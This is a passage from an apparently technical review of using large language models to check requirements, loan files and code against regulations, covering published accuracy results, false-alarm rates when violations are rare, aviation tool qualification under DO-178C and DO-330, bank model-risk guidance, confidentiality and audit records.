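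A newer model did better on omissions when it checked one rule at a time against a whole document. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a test at Erste Bank in Austria. Claude Opus 4.8 extracted rules from the bank's lending policy, and Voboril kept 36 of them. The model then checked 11 real corporate loan applications against each rule. It found 11 of the 13 policy exceptions the bank already knew about, and some that people had overlooked. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is wide, from about 58% to 96%.

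One rule requires a full environmental and social questionnaire from companies above a certain turnover and a shorter "heatmap" from those below it. The model determined that a company was below the threshold and detected that the heatmap was missing.

One of the two exceptions it missed was also an omission. The new loan had no covenants, which are promises by the borrower, such as keeping a financial ratio above a set level. But the application listed covenants from an earlier loan, and the model failed to identify which loan they belonged to. A requirements specification could cause the same error if it had a consent step for one feature but not for another.

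The model also flagged an industry risk analysis as missing. Voboril counts this as correct because the analysis was not in the files the model received, but the bank may have had it elsewhere. Of the 396 checks, 25 returned "missing information", mostly because a rule referred to a document that the model could not open.

### Conditions and exceptions in other articles

A model may flag a requirement that the law allows if it overlooks an exception, or miss a violation if it overlooks an additional duty. Both errors are likely when the system gives the model one sentence of a legal text at a time.

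In *Enhancing Legal Compliance and Regulation Analysis with Large Language Models*, Hassani (2024) compared how well models analyzed single sentences and whole paragraphs from data processing agreements, which are contracts about handling personal data. The models had to identify which GDPR rules each passage addressed. GPT-4's accuracy was 41% with single sentences and 81% with whole paragraphs. GPT-3.5 improved from 30% to 63%, and Mixtral from 33% to 69%. Hassani points out that a sentence may rely on an earlier definition or refer to another provision. These models are old, but newer ones also can't use definitions they aren't given.

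Giving the model a whole paragraph of the regulation doesn't help when the exception is in a different article. A system can follow cross-references, but only those it recognizes. Nair and Anish's automatic extraction found 84% of the cross-references in the GDPR and 87% in the EU AI Act, and almost everything it extracted was correct. It missed 36 references in the GDPR and 44 in the AI Act, mostly ones with unusual wording, such as "paragraphs 1 and 2" without an article number.

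Cross-references also make explanations less reliable. Guo and colleagues measured how often the source text supported their system's output:

| Cross-references in the obligation | Output supported by the source |
|---|---|
| None | 97.1% |
| One | 93.4% |
| Two | 89.8% |
| Three or more | 84.6% |

For obligations with nested conditions across several articles, the figure was about 79%, based on 38 cases. The researchers therefore require an analyst to review every serious finding whose obligation has three or more cross-references. The experts who labelled the data also agreed less about where cross-references led (κ = 0.78) than about whether a sentence stated an obligation, a permission, a prohibition or a recommendation (κ = 0.89). The ground truth is therefore also less certain for the rules the system handles worst.

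### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The GDPR uses terms such as "legitimate interests" and "strictly necessary", which are hard to apply without knowing how regulators and courts interpret them. Das and colleagues report that their two checking models often disagreed about vaguely worded clauses. They treat disagreement as a sign that the clause is ambiguous and pass the question to a person.

Agreement between models is limited evidence that a flag is correct, because both may misunderstand a term in the same way. Das and colleagues ran their system on requirement specifications from 20 projects, using the GDPR and the EU's Data Act. Some false alarms remained after the two models rechecked the flags they disagreed on. In a video search project, Mixtral still had four and Command R+ had one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked each specification with a single prompt, also raised false alarms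 in several projects. The study doesn't report recall. No legal experts took part, so some flags it counts as correct may be wrong.

Requirements can also be too vague to check. *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements* (2026), an industrial report on a related task, recommends separating contradictory, ambiguous and underspecified requirements from those that a program can enforce. Without this step, automated checks can create false confidence. For example, nobody can tell whether a requirement that software respond "quickly" meets a limit of 5 milliseconds, so a verdict of "conforms" would mean very little.

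### Outdated and missing rules

A model's knowledge of a law stops at the end of its training. Retrieval can supply newer text, but only if somebody keeps the collection of legal texts up to date. A requirement can become illegal without any change to its wording, so a team has to repeat the check when the law changes.

Test sets go out of date as well. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) tested AI assistants on 110 questions about the EU AI Act. The expected answers reflect the law on 1 May 2026, but testing continued until about mid-August, and amendments with new deadlines and prohibitions came into force on 27 July. An assistant that searched the web and gave a new deadline could therefore have lost marks even though its answer was up to date.

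Guo and colleagues update their collection every night, and new provisions take a median of 18 hours to enter the graph. Until then, the system relies on text search without the graph, which lowered F1 by 4.6 points in their tests. One amendment to Basel III caused more trouble because it introduced nested conditions. The system detected the problem within six hours from unusual confidence scores, but retraining took up to 48 hours.

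A delay of a day or two in adding a rule hardly matters to a team that is writing requirements. Never adding the rule is much more serious, because the system then cannot flag violations of it.

### Provisions that differ between countries

Two countries may use the same word for different duties. Das and colleagues give the example of "consent", which can have one meaning under the GDPR and another under a national law. A model trained on a lot of text about the GDPR could apply the wrong definition.

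*Can Large Language Models Detect Real-World Android Software Compliance Violations?* (Zhang, Ran and Tang, 2025) compared six models on the data protection laws of Brazil, Singapore and Canada. The models examined Android app code rather than requirements, and had to name the articles the code violated.

The benchmark has two tasks. In "localization", the model receives a file, a module or a line of code with a little context and must name the articles. Despite the task's name, it doesn't have to find the location. In "judgment", the model receives a selected snippet. The scores combine several measures into a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is perfect, so they are not percentages of correct answers.

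| Model | Localization: Brazil | Singapore | Canada | Judgment: Brazil | Singapore | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
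| o1 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

The models were almost equally good at judging snippets but differed greatly in localization. Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to the leaders on snippets and had the lowest overall localization score. A test that gives a model only well-chosen passages can therefore hide a serious weakness. The reverse pattern, good localization with poor judgment, did not appear, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest overall score on both tasks. (The paper's text sometimes describes GPT-4o as the overall leader, but the scores put Claude 3.5 Sonnet first.)

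Results also varied with the country whose law was being applied. GPT-4o ranked first of six models at judging snippets under Brazilian law but fifth under Singapore's. All six models had their highest localization scores under Canadian law. The laws divide and number their duties differently, so some of this variation may come from the labels rather than from how well the models understand the law. Either way, a company that expands into another country can't assume that its old test results still apply.

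### Wrong explanations and wrong citations

A model can identify a problem and still give the wrong verdict, as happened with the other policy exception that Claude Opus 4.8 missed at Erste Bank. The model correctly identified that the exception applied, but returned "compliant" because the loan application already mentioned it. The bank wanted such exceptions flagged, and anyone who read only the flags would have missed this one. A clearer definition of the verdicts might have prevented the mistake.

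A correct verdict can also come with an explanation that the source text doesn't support, and F1 doesn't measure this. Guo and colleagues use a separate model to filter out unsupported explanations. When they removed this filter, the share of supported output fell from 94.2% to 86.7%, but F1 fell only from 87.7% to 87.2%.

The filter also makes mistakes. It disagreed with experts on 16 of 200 outputs. About ten of these disagreements involved confusion between neighbouring provisions, such as Article 25(1) and Article 25(2), and about four more involved the difference between "should" and "shall". A program can easily catch an invented citation by checking whether the article exists, but it is harder to notice when a real article doesn't support the claim.

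Das and colleagues mention invented articles as a risk but don't measure how often they occur. Virgolin and colleagues score citations separately from answers, so a good explanation can't make up for poor references. Their strict citation score also considers the paragraph number, while the looser one requires only the right article. In a harder version of the test, the user warns the assistant that its answer may contain hallucinations and asks it to reconsider. Only the second answer counts, so an assistant that abandons a correct answer after the warning loses marks.

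Buying a specialist product doesn't necessarily solve these problems. Only two of the five purpose-built assistants in that test consistently beat the general-purpose systems. Sadhu and colleagues got an even worse result when they adapted Llama Guard 3, a model designed to filter unsafe content, to check compliance. It labeled 98.5% of cases "compliant" and was right only 51% of the time.

### The Virginia Tech study

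Some of the most detailed evidence about unreliable flags comes from a study of requirement quality by Shefa and colleagues at Virginia Tech and the University of Arizona. They gave large language models 13 requirements from a NASA design challenge for a robotic manipulator on the International Space Station, along with a description of the project and an account of how the device would operate.

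The models had to mark each requirement against nine criteria. Seven are INCOSE quality criteria, and the other two are "no issues" and "unsure of category". This gives 117 possible marks across all the requirements. Three evaluators, two of them with decades of experience, judged the requirements independently and then agreed on the ground truth. They found 30 problems, about 26% of the 117 possible marks.

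Shefa and colleagues ran ten models 100 times each. Their main model, Claude Opus 4.7, had median scores of 33% for recall, 48% for precision and 40% for F1. In a typical run it found 10 of the 30 problems and raised about as many false alarms. A program that marked all 117 places would have had an F1 of 41%.

The next table breaks down the results for Opus 4.7. The number of problems under each criterion is calculated from the published rates.

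| Criterion | Problems | Median recall | Sound requirements flagged (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | 1 | 0% | 17% |
| Correct | 9 | 11% | 0% |
| Complete | 2 | 50% | 9% |
| Singular | 2 | 50% | 18% |
| Appropriate | 2 | 50% | 0% |
| Unambiguous | 4 | 50% | 33% |
| Conforming | 10 | 50% | 67% |

Opus 4.7 missed the only necessity problem in every run. The evidence on correctness is stronger because there were nine such problems, and the model missed about 90% of them. Correctness is also the most relevant to compliance, since it concerns whether a requirement agrees with a higher-level need or requirement. To judge this, the model has to connect the requirement with the purpose of the whole project.

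The model did better on ambiguity and conformity to a standard style, which a reader can often judge from the sentence alone. But it also wrongly flagged many sound requirements under these two criteria.

### Different results from the same model

Across the 100 runs, all with the same prompt and requirements, Opus 4.7 found between 4 and 15 of the 30 problems (13% to 50% recall). Its precision ranged from 24% to 65%. A team that ran the check once couldn't tell whether it had got a good run or a bad one.

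Even at a temperature of 0, the recall of GPT-5.4 still ranged from 20% to 50%. Combining the flags from several runs could recover problems that the model finds only some of the time, but it would also add more false alarms.

Extracting written rules probably leaves less room for variation than judging whether a requirement is good. When Voboril extracted rules from the bank's policy five times, 33 of the 37 different rules appeared in every run, including all 16 that an expert considered critical. Voboril doesn't report repeated runs of the verdicts, so they may have been less stable.

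### Newer models are not always better

The table shows the results for all ten models on the NASA requirements.

| Model | Released | Median recall | Range of recall | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 13% | 7–20% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 10% | 7–17% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 27% | 17–43% | 29% |
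| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 33% | 13–50% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0% | 0–7% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47% | 20–63% | 43% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 27% | 13–67% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 40% | 17–57% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 30% | 13–63% | 30% |

The Claude models mostly improved, but none of the later GPT models matched GPT-5. (The paper's abstract lists 47% as the best Anthropic model's recall, but the detailed results list it as GPT-5's.) GPT-4o's F1 is above zero even though its median recall is zero, presumably because the F1 median leaves out runs in which F1 was undefined.

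The exact ranking is uncertain because all 100 runs used the same 30 problems, and GPT-5's lead over GPT-5.5 amounts to about five problems. Shefa and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 20 requirements for a device that fetches books for people in wheelchairs. Engineering students with no training in the subject had written the requirements in 20 minutes, so the problems were more obvious.

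Median recall was higher for all ten models on this second set, and GPT-5 again came first, with 61%. Some of the other rankings changed, with GPT-5.5 ahead of GPT-5.4 (53% to 42%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ahead of the newer Opus 4.7 (40% to 35%).

Precision and F1 rose even more, partly because real problems made up a larger share of the possible marks in the second set (about 58%, judging from GPT-5's scores, compared with 26% in the NASA set). That difference alone would have raised GPT-5's precision from about 40% to 73%. The rest of the rise, to 97%, came from fewer false alarms. GPT-5's F1 of 75% was the highest of any model, but a program that marked everything would have scored 74%.

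Results on other tasks are mixed. In the Android study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lower overall than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But in *EADC* (2026), a benchmark on recognizing compliance risks in requests to a model, performance improved with model capacity. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 beat its human baseline overall, while most of the 24 models did much worse. A team should therefore repeat its own test before switching to a newer model, even one that leads the general rankings.

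### How far the quality results apply to compliance

Shefa and colleagues' models had no regulation to compare with the requirements, and no search step supplied the higher-level requirement behind each one. This probably made correctness much harder to judge than it would be in a system that puts both texts in the prompt. The 33% recall of Opus 4.7 is therefore not an estimate of how many regulatory violations a model would find.

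The study also used only one plain prompt, without examples. The prompt defined each criterion by what a good requirement does, but told the model to mark the criterion when a requirement failed it. A model could confuse meeting a criterion with failing it, which might have lowered the scores. Shefa and colleagues expect better prompts and added context to improve the results, and larger and more complex systems to make the task harder.

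The Erste Bank test suggests that written rules and narrower questions help. Opus 4.8 checked one explicit rule at a time and found 11 of the 13 known exceptions. The lower end of the 95% interval is 58%, well above the 33% for Opus 4.7. But the model, the documents and the kind of problem also differed, so the comparison can't show which change mattered.

The variation between runs is more likely to carry over to compliance checking, which also involves judgment. The difficulty with problems that depend on information outside the sentence is also more likely to carry over. Researchers could test whether missing text causes that difficulty by giving the same models each NASA requirement together with the need or higher-level requirement it came from. If recall for correctness rose sharply, the missing text was the main problem. If it stayed near 11%, better retrieval would not be enough.

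## What a flag is worth in a real review

Even a system with low error rates can raise mostly false alarms if there are few violations. In the two test sets of Masoudifard and colleagues, 13% of the X-38 pairs and 30% of the broker pairs were violations. A specification that engineers have already worked on for months probably contains a much smaller share, so precision in a real review is likely to be lower than the published 82% or 85%.

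### Precision when violations are rare

Suppose a team checks 1,000 pairs, 20 of which are violations. In the 2024 confusion matrices, the GPT-4o system caught 94.4% of the X-38 violations and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the other X-38 pairs. At those rates, it would flag about 19 of the team's 20 violations and about 29 of the 980 other pairs. At the broker rates of 88.2% and 7.1%, it would flag about 18 violations and 70 other pairs.

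If the false alarm rate is the share of non-violations that the system flags, then

precision = prevalence × recall / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate)

X-38 rates: 0.02 × 0.944 / (0.02 × 0.944 + 0.98 × 0.030) = 39%

Broker rates: 0.02 × 0.882 / (0.02 × 0.882 + 0.98 × 0.071) = 20%.

The model performs as well in a real review as it did in the test, but it raises more false flags because a real review contains many more harmless pairs.

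| Share of pairs that are violations | Precision, X-38 rates | Precision, broker rates |
|---|---|---|
| As in the test set | 82% | 85% |
| 5% | 62% | 40% |
| 2% | 39% | 20% |
| 1% | 24% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 1% |

If 2% of requirements conflict with regulations, the X-38 system would have to cut its false alarm rate from 3.0% to about 0.4% to get back to 82% of its flags being correct.

All this assumes that the published rates carry over to another specification. The test sets are small, so the rates themselves are uncertain. The 95% interval for the X-38 false alarm rate runs from 1.7% to 5.3%, which alone would put the precision anywhere between 27% and 53%. Recall could also be lower for violations that nobody seeded. The original X-38 specification is on a public university website, so GPT-4o may have seen the correct wording in training, an advantage it would not have with a company's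 unpublished specification.

The bank system of Guo and colleagues had a precision of 90.7% in four months of real use, partly because gaps were common there. The system and the analysts found 1,174 gaps in 9,847 regulatory updates, so about 12% of updates had a gap if each gap belonged to a different update. On the same assumption, the false alarm rate was 1.3%, less than half the X-38 rate. If only 2% of updates had contained gaps, the system's precision would have been about 59%.

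### An extra check, a filter or a replacement

A precision of 39% may be acceptable, depending on how the team uses the flags. The team can run the tool after people have reviewed everything, have people read only the flagged pairs, or let the tool replace the review.

The table compares these uses for the same 1,000 pairs. It assumes that reviewers recognize 80% of the violations they read, which is a made-up figure, and that the tool's mistakes are independent of the reviewers'.

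| Use | Pairs read, X-38 rates | Violations missed, X-38 rates | Pairs read, broker rates | Violations missed, broker rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review without the tool | 1,000 | 4.0 | 1,000 | 4.0 |
| Full review, then the tool | 1,033 | 1.0 | 1,073 | 1.2 |
| People read only the flags | 48 | 4.9 | 87 | 5.9 |
| Nobody reads, every flag counts | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 2.4 |

As an extra check, the tool adds very little reading and catches most of the remaining violations. At the X-38 rates, only about 11% of the new flags would be real, because the reviewers have already found the easy violations, but 33 extra pairs are not much to read after 1,000. If the tool misses a violation, the team is no worse off than without the tool. The true benefit is probably smaller than in the table, since violations that people overlook, such as omissions, are often hard for a model too.

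As a filter, the tool saves about 950 readings at the X-38 rates and lets through roughly one more violation than a full review would. If each pair takes five minutes to read, which is another assumption, the team saves about 89 hours for each additional missed violation. At the broker rates, it saves about 40 hours. Whether the filter is worth using depends on the consequences of a missed violation. For flight software, 89 hours of an engineer's time costs much less than finding the error in integration and test, let alone in flight. For a minor rule about a broker's website, the filter may be the better choice.

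People could also find more violations with the filter than in a full review if they read 48 pairs more carefully than 1,000. At the X-38 rates, they would have to recognize 85% of the violations among the flagged pairs instead of 80%, and at the broker rates, 91%. Many teams would never read all 1,000 pairs. A team with time for only 48 would find about one violation by picking pairs at random and about 15 by reading the flagged pairs.

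The last row looks surprisingly good because no reviewer wrongly dismisses a real violation. But engineers would unnecessarily change up to 29 compliant requirements at the X-38 rates, or 70 at the broker rates, and any of those changes could introduce a new error. Nobody would be able to notice a missed violation until testing, or until a customer or regulator found it. Even a good tool may miss some. If misses are independent, the chance of catching all 20 violations is about 32% at the X-38 rates and 8% at the broker rates.

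### Do reviewers check the flags?

Masoudifard and colleagues warn against over-reliance on AI and recommend human oversight, but they did not test reviewers. Direct evidence about people who review compliance flags is scarce. The closest evidence is the small experiment by Lubos and colleagues on requirement quality, but its results can't separate over-reliance from the effect of helpful explanations.

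Low precision may instead lead reviewers to dismiss flags too readily. At the broker rates, with a prevalence of 2%, four flags in five are false, so a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 80% of the time. After a few dozen false alarms, a reviewer needs some discipline to read the next flag as if it might be real.

Evidence on whether flags save time is also indirect. Xue and colleagues' test generator took less than half as long as experts working by hand, even including expert review, but generating tests is a different task from flagging conflicts. Checking a flag should be faster than reading a pair from scratch if the explanation points to the right words. If the explanation is plausible but wrong, checking could take longer because the reviewer has to work out why it is wrong.

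A team can test whether its reviewers are checking flags by measuring how often they confirm them. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) similarly suggests that a hypothetical hospital investigating an AI assistant for writing medical notes would need to know how often doctors accepted drafts with minimal edits. If the precision of the flags is probably around 40% and reviewers confirm 90% of them, the reviewers are almost certainly not checking them.

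Finding what the tool has missed is harder. When violations are rare, reading a random sample of unflagged pairs is unlikely to reveal one. At the X-38 rates, about one violation is left among 952 unflagged pairs, so a sample of 100 has an 11% chance of containing it. The team learns more for the same effort by adding known violations to the specification and checking whether the tool flags them, although these may be easier to find than real ones. A full manual review of one section would avoid that problem.

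### When an aviation tool needs qualification

In civil aviation, the way a team uses the flags also determines whether the tool needs formal approval, called qualification. The rules are in DO-178C and its companion DO-330, which covers software tools. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* lists both, along with their European equivalents. (EASA is the European Union's aviation safety agency.)

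LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, a briefing from a testing-tool vendor, quotes DO-178C on the purpose of qualification. If a tool replaces, shortens or automates some step, the team must be able to trust the result at least as much as if it had carried out that step in the usual way. Rapita Systems, another tool vendor, says a verification tool needs qualification if the team doesn't plan to review its output manually.

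A requirement checker's output includes every "conforms" as well as every flag. In the X-38 example, people who read only the flags have reviewed about 5% of the output. A checker used as a filter in this way would therefore need qualification, even though a person confirms every violation it reports. It would not need qualification if the team ran it as an extra check after a full manual review, as long as they didn't use its results to justify doing less elsewhere.

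How strict the qualification is depends on the possible effect of a tool error and on the software level. There are five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains the three criteria that DO-178C uses to choose between them:

| Criterion | Situation | Qualification level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error | Up to TQL-1 |
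| 2 | The tool could fail to detect an error, and the team also uses its result to justify reducing other work | TQL-4 for software at Levels A and B, otherwise TQL-5 |
| 3 | The tool could fail to detect an error, and the team claims credit only for the check that the tool performs | TQL-5 |

A checker that only replaces the manual check against the system requirements (objective A-3.1) would meet criterion 3. Pothon's example of a criterion 3 tool is a program that checks source code against a coding standard. Criterion 2 would apply if the team also argued that a clean result made some later review or test unnecessary, because skipping it would remove one of the successive checks that DO-178C relies on to catch errors.

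At TQL-5, the user writes a document called the tool operational requirements, which states what the tool must do in the project. The user then reviews whether those requirements are complete and relevant to the credit claimed, installs the tool where the project will use it, and tests it there. TQL-4 also requires a description of all the tool's functions and evidence that the tool matches it. This is hard to meet with a general language model, which has many functions unrelated to the project. If the team lacks the data for TQL-4, it can still qualify the tool at TQL-5 and claim credit only for the direct check.

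### Why a language model is hard to qualify

Even TQL-5 is a problem, because a test is convincing only if the tool will behave the same way afterwards. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey about a program that verifies software, points out that certification standards assume a verification tool gives the same output for the same input. Language models can break this assumption in several ways, and the survey suggests a partial remedy for most of them:

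| What changes the output | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Running the same prompt again | Temperature 0 and a fixed seed | Small differences caused by the computing infrastructure |
| A new version of the model | Keep one version, or rerun a stored set of cases to detect changes | The old version may not be available for ever |
| A harmless change in the prompt's wording | None that works well | The model may give a different verdict |

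The last row also applies to requirements, since they are part of the prompt. If an engineer replaces "shall synchronize" with "shall bring into step" in requirement 008, the verdict may change even though the meaning hasn't.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) attributes the difficulty to DO-178C, whose concept of traceability assumes deterministic behaviour. That argument is mainly about neural networks that must themselves be certified. A checker used in an office is less dangerous because it can't directly affect an aircraft, but a tester has the same difficulty showing what it will do next time.

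Making the model repeatable would not be enough, because a frozen model that overlooks missing requirements will overlook them every time. The team would also have to write operational requirements that the model can meet. The best published system missed 3 of 54 fairly simple violations, so "flag every violation" is not such a requirement. A requirement to "flag at least 94% of violations" is testable, but an authority might reasonably ask what happens to the other 6%.

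One way around this is to keep the model's answer from taking effect until something else has checked it. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, propose this for regulated software development. Before the model runs, the team defines the properties an acceptable result must have and records the configuration. The model's output can vary within those bounds, but it becomes part of the official software state only after passing the check. This works well for flags, because a program can confirm that the cited passage exists and a person can judge the rest. It doesn't work for a wrong "conforms" verdict, because checking one means comparing the requirement with the regulation again.

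Formulas are more promising for numerical limits, because the team would need to qualify only the program that compares them. An engineer would still have to approve every formula, so formulas would save less work than an automatic verdict.

### Where EASA and the FAA come in

EASA also has guidance on AI, which classifies systems by how autonomous they are. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) applies this guidance to a tool that suggests possible accident scenarios to safety analysts. The paper places the tool at Level 1A, "Human Augmentation", because experts review every scenario before it enters any document relevant to certification. A requirement checker used as an extra check would seem to fit the same level. One used as a filter fits less well, because people never see the pairs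 it removes.

Mascia and colleagues describe their tool as a candidate for acceptance by EASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), its American counterpart, but don't claim certification credit for it. Acceptance would still require trials on real certification programmes, a definition of the conditions in which the model is supposed to work, and monitoring for hallucinations and changes in the model's behaviour.

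Tools that do a simpler job are not necessarily more mature. *CertiA360* (Macedo, Fernandes and Ribeiro, 2025) presents a program that maintains trace links and shows which documents a change affects. Aerospace specialists helped develop it, but it is a proof of concept without DO-330 qualification.

### Model risk rules for banks

The closest thing banks have to tool qualification is model risk management, the practice of testing and supervising models whose errors could lead to bad decisions. In the United States, the main text since 17 April 2026 has been the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other banking agencies. It replaces SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance that much of the older literature cites.

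Bank regulators' updated guidance on risk management models excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which can take actions on its own. The regulators explain in a footnote that both are new and changing quickly, and they leave banks to choose suitable controls for such tools through their own risk management. According to *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, the agencies plan a separate request for information on AI models, including these two kinds.

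A bank could still use the guidance's methods for a requirement checker. It would validate the tool before first use, compare its output with what turned out to be true, and keep monitoring it. It would also need "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent of the people who built it, and have enough standing to get it changed. These steps apply to purchased models too, even when the vendor keeps the code and data secret. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, but supervisors can act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

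More recent advice does cover language models. On 4 November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is now the American government's name for artificial intelligence, so the framework covers ordinary chatbots as well as more advanced systems.

The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow, regardless of how complex the technology is. For example, a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. By this reasoning, a checker needs light controls if it supplements the existing review and much stricter ones if it replaces that review. The Federal Reserve's guidance would give more weight to the tool's purpose, since it treats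 models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements as generally riskier. A cautious bank would consider both the tool's purpose and the consequences of a failure.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, stresses that the framework creates no new requirements for banks, but it does show what an examiner may ask about. The framework distinguishes a "human in the loop", who approves each output before anyone uses it, from a "human on the loop", who watches the system and can step in. A reviewer who reads only the flags is in the loop for those, but has little oversight of the requirements the model didn't flag.

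The framework also covers monitoring average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. A requirement checker needs both kinds of monitoring, because it can have a good F1 score and still miss the most serious violation.

Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks and that their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers for examining AI.

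### Confidential and export-controlled specifications

Before evaluating a model's accuracy, a company has to decide whether it can show the model its specification. With a hosted model, every requirement in a prompt goes to the provider's servers. Contracts may forbid this, and for aerospace technology it may count as an export if the servers or the people with access to them are in another country. Removing names helps only a little, because the sensitive part is often the technical detail that the model needs for the comparison.

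The search creates further copies of the specification's content. Morrison Foerster's summary lists prompts, outputs, embeddings and logs as new data that a bank may have to manage. In a requirement checker, the embeddings represent the specification and the explanations often repeat it, so a company that deletes only the original document still has much of its content.

The company can instead run a model on its own computers. It then controls access to the text and can keep the same version of the model for as long as it likes, which removes one obstacle to repeatable results. The best hosted models may not be available in this form, but that does not always matter. In the German Aerospace Center's test on ambiguous requirements, DeepSeek v3.1, which companies can run themselves, did slightly better than the hosted-only Claude Sonnet 4.

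If the local model is weaker, the main effect may be more false alarms. GPT-4o-mini found as many X-38 violations as GPT-4o but raised 39 false alarms instead of 11. At those rates, a review of 1,000 pairs with 20 violations would produce about 104 false alarms instead of 29, and precision would be 15% instead of 39%. A company with export-controlled documents might accept this, since it would otherwise have to read every pair.

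Confidentiality also limits the evidence. Macedo and colleagues note that it usually prevents researchers from getting industrial data, so a company often has to measure error rates on its own documents.

### What to record about each verdict

If a regulator or an accident investigator asks about a requirement years later, the company may have only its records of the check to rely on. The provider may have withdrawn the model, and even the same model might give a different answer if rerun.

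Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail, a chronological record that no one can alter without leaving evidence. It links technical details, such as the model version, to decisions, such as the approval to use it. They illustrate the need with a fictional bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank must find out which version of the model was running, with which prompts and settings, and who had approved it. In many organizations this information is scattered across logs, configuration files and emails.

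For a requirement checker, the record of one verdict can be short. This made-up example uses the altered version of requirement 008:

| Record | Example | What it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement and its version | Requirement 008, with a skew of 3.5 seconds | Has anyone changed the requirement since? |
| Rule and its version | Passage 3.1.6, with the edition and date of the document | Was this the rule in force at the time? |
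| Passages found and passage cited | Five passages found, 3.1.6 cited | Did the model receive the 2.5-second limit? |
| Model, settings and prompt | Exact model version, temperature, seed and prompt version | Does a newly discovered fault affect this verdict? |
| Verdict and explanation | "Violates", because 3.5 is more than 2.5 | What did the reviewer see? |
| Reviewer's decision | False alarm, because the requirement covers every skew up to 3.5 seconds, with name and date | Who decided, and why? |

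Ojewale and colleagues recommend versioning prompts and search indexes along with the model. A changed similarity threshold can make the system miss a rule, just as a worse model can, so it should be recorded too.

The company should keep these records for unflagged pairs too, and note which ones nobody reviewed. Otherwise it can't tell later whether the system judged a pair to be compliant, never found the rule, or never checked the requirement. When a rule changes, the records also show which requirements the team compared with the old version and has to check again.

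Over time, the company can use its reviewers' decisions to calculate precision, though not recall. This precision figure is more useful than one from another company's documents.
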